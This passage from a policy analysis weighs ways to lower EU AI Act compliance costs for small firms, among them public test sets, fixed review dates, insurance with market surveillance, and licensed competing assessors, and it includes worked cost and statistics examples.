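A public body could pay for something that small firms need and can't afford, such as a large set of test cases. In an earlier example, the CV-screening tool recognised 84% of suitable men and 79% of suitable women. How much that gap means depends on the number of applications in the test. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and each group contains n people, the margin of error at the usual 95% level is

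1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

With 200 suitable men and 200 suitable women, the margin of error is 7.6 percentage points, so the five-point gap could be chance. With 5,000 of each, it is 1.5 points, and the gap is almost certainly real. A 12-person firm may have records for 400 suitable people but is unlikely to have them for 10,000.

Firms can't easily build such a test set together if it includes sensitive data. The amended Act lets a provider use information such as ethnicity or health to look for bias, but only if other data won't work. The provider can't pass the data to anyone else and must delete it after correcting the bias. A public body would probably have to recruit volunteers who agree to the use of their data.

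It would also have to keep the test cases secret and replace them regularly. Otherwise a firm could train its tool on them and score well without improving the tool, much as eBay sellers worked on whatever earned them a badge.

Existing tools are more basic. The Commission opened a help desk and an information platform for the AI Act in October 2025. RPC's *EU Commission advances AI Act rollout with new Service Desk* describes them as a starting point that can't replace legal advice. The Commission has also drafted a template for assessing a system's effects on fundamental rights and plans to turn it into an automated tool, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. But the template is for certain organisations that use high-risk systems, not the firms that make them. The Commission must now also request standards that let makers of regulated products show compliance with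 the AI Act and the law that covers their product together.

There is some evidence that help of this kind works. Stern, for example, found that approvals came faster after the FDA published guidance for applicants. The main objection is that taxpayers would pay for work that companies now pay for. A test set costs about the same whether ten firms use it or a thousand, so the public expense is easiest to defend for common products such as hiring tools.

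### Review on a fixed date

A new type of product could start on a strict route and move to a lighter one once engineers understand how it fails. Rogers's results support the lighter route for old device types but not for new ones. The FDA took about ten years to reclassify contact lenses, so a review might never happen if the law left its timing open. A fixed date, say five years after the first certificates, would force the regulator to decide.

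The AI Act has parts of such a system. The Commission can require notified bodies for more uses. It must also consider every year whether to change the list of high-risk uses, and it can remove a use from the list. It has no power to move biometric systems to self-declaration.

A lighter route also needs a trigger for moving the product back. Suppose 100 systems of one type normally cause two serious incidents a year between them, and the lighter route triples the true rate to six. Because incidents vary by chance, any trigger will sometimes be wrong:

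| Incidents in a year that trigger a return | Chance of a false alarm at the normal rate | Chance of detecting the higher rate in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 14% | 85% |
| 6 or more | 2% | 55% |

The lower trigger is better if a return only means an urgent review, and the higher one is better if every firm would immediately have to hire a notified body. Either trigger should count incidents per system or per use, because a lighter route attracts more products, and total incidents would rise even if each product were just as safe. For hiring tools, incident reports would miss most of the harm, so the regulator would have to test a random sample of products.

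Small firms would gain most from lighter rules where the first route requires a notified body. They would also have the most to lose if that requirement suddenly returned, because a start-up that entered under the lighter rules might not be able to afford an outside assessment. A year's notice would help, but the change shouldn't wait where people are in danger.

Trade unions have objected to a recent change of regime that had no such safeguards. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, criticise the decision to move machinery out of the AI Act's directly applicable high-risk rules. They describe a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes, with no record that would show why. They argue that until the Commission writes equivalent requirements into machinery law, technical standards can't create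 protections that the law doesn't guarantee. The AI Act's duties for machinery would not have applied before the Commission's August 2028 deadline either, so workers lose protection only if the Commission is late or writes weaker rules. It would be safer to adopt the replacement rules before moving the product.

### Lighter checks with insurance and surveillance

Legislators could ask for less before sale if firms had to carry the kind of insurance Shavell discusses and authorities checked more products afterwards.

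Insurance gives a firm a reason to test its product only if victims make claims. In the earlier example, a screening tool had a 2% yearly chance of causing €50 million of harm, and testing that cost €200,000 would halve that chance. If r is the share of the harm that leads to successful claims, an insurer that makes no profit charges

r × 2% × €50 million

without testing, and half as much with it. If every victim claims, testing saves the firm €500,000 in premiums, so it pays for itself. If only 5% of the harm leads to claims, the premium is just €50,000 and testing saves €25,000. The firm has a financial reason to test only if r is above 40%, which is unlikely when most rejected applicants never learn what happened.

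The EU's revised product liability rules, which cover products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. They compensate people for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for discrimination on its own. Compulsory insurance therefore suits a hospital triage tool much better than a hiring tool. It would suit few volunteer projects, because most have no income to pay a premium.

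Where victims don't claim, the authorities have to do more. As calculated earlier, they would have to catch about 31% of dishonest 12-person firms each year to make cheating unprofitable. Suppose a country has 2,000 such providers, reading one file takes five working days, and an inspector works 200 days a year. Checking 31% of the files at random would then take about 16 inspectors. If the maximum fine for a firm of this size rose from €45,000 to €150,000, checking 20% would be enough, and that would take ten inspectors. Both staffing figures assume that an inspector always recognises a false file.

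Finding qualified inspectors may be harder than paying them. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 staff just before its new powers were due to begin. In November 2026, three civil society groups published an open letter urging EU leaders to build the capacity to verify what developers of these models declare, according to Uuk. The same lack of capacity affects checks on hiring tools whose makers declare their own conformity, and those makers are more numerous and less visible.

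The best evidence for relying on liability comes from the old device types that Rogers studied, where injured patients could sue. No country has tried this combination on AI systems. Relaxing the checks before building up surveillance would leave a gap in protection.

### Licensed assessors that compete

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes a larger change, in which a government would set the result it wants and license private regulators to achieve it. Each developer would have to hire a licensed regulator of its choice. The government would check the regulators' results and withdraw the licence of any that failed.

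For example, the government might require a hiring tool to recognize suitable men and suitable women at rates no more than two percentage points apart. One licensed regulator might test each tool every month with hidden applications, while another might inspect the training data. A notified body, by contrast, follows a procedure set by law. Competition between regulators could produce a cheap automated check for small firms, and the regulator that developed it could spread the development cost over many clients.

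Competition could equally reward leniency, since the developer pays the regulator and can switch to another. The PIP scandal showed that a privately paid assessor may see very little even without that pressure. The government would need good measurements of harm to know whether a cheap regulator was also careless, and with them it could also supervise developers directly. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which would be a customer in such a market.

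An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how to limit the conflict of interest. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied factories that had been choosing and paying their own pollution auditors. These auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a common fund, and had others repeat some of their measurements. The auditors became 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things together, so it can't show which mattered most. Applied to AI, this design would also remove the developer's free choice of assessor, which Hadfield and Clark rely on to lower costs.

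A 2025 California bill, SB 813, proposed voluntary certification. The state's attorney general would designate private organisations to certify AI models, and developers of certified models would gain some protection from injury lawsuits. That protection might attract small firms that fear a ruinous claim. But Rogers attributes safer devices partly to makers losing a similar defence, so the bill could reduce the pressure that lawsuits put on developers while relying on an untested form of certification.

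### Comparing the designs

| Design | Fixed cost removed | Risk to safety | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified form and quality system | High, if the guidelines reduce staff time | Low if firms keep their tests, higher if they don't | Weak: cost forecasts only |
| Sandboxes | Moderate for participants, almost none for others | Low, unless countries compete on leniency | Moderate for fundraising, weak for entry |
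| Reusable evidence | Low | Moderate: one missed fault can reach many products | Weak |
| Public tests, free standards and shared tools | Moderate | Low, if the tests stay secret | Moderate: FDA guidance |
| Review on a fixed date | High where it removes a notified body | Moderate for old technologies, high for new ones | Moderate: device reclassification |
| Insurance and surveillance | Moderate, but premiums may cancel the saving | High where victims don't know they were harmed | Weak for AI |
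| Licensed assessors | Uncertain | Moderate to high | Weak for the whole design, good for independent payment |

The simplified quality system and the public tests and tools are the best choices for the 12-person firm. The first reduces its largest yearly cost, the second makes its assessment more informative, and neither requires it to test less.

On the high estimate, the firm pays €142,000 in one-off costs and €75,000 a year. Suppose the simplified system lets an existing employee manage compliance one day a week, which reduces the yearly cost to €25,000. Suppose also that public templates, tests and advice halve the one-off costs. The firm has 40 customers, so over five years it would pay:

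| | First year | Each later year | Average per customer per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither design | €217,000 | €75,000 | €2,585 |
| Simplified quality system only | €167,000 | €25,000 | €1,335 |
| Public tests and tools only | €146,000 | €75,000 | €2,230 |
| Both | €96,000 | €25,000 | €980 |

In the earlier example, a trusted certificate let the firm charge each customer €1,100 more a year. That increase would cover the cost only with both designs. The public test could also make the firm's declaration more believable, because an employer could see a result the firm didn't produce itself.

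The firm would still need the missing harmonised standards. It also needs the guidelines soon, because if the Commission publishes them in September 2027, three months before the deadline, the firm will probably have already paid for the full quality system.
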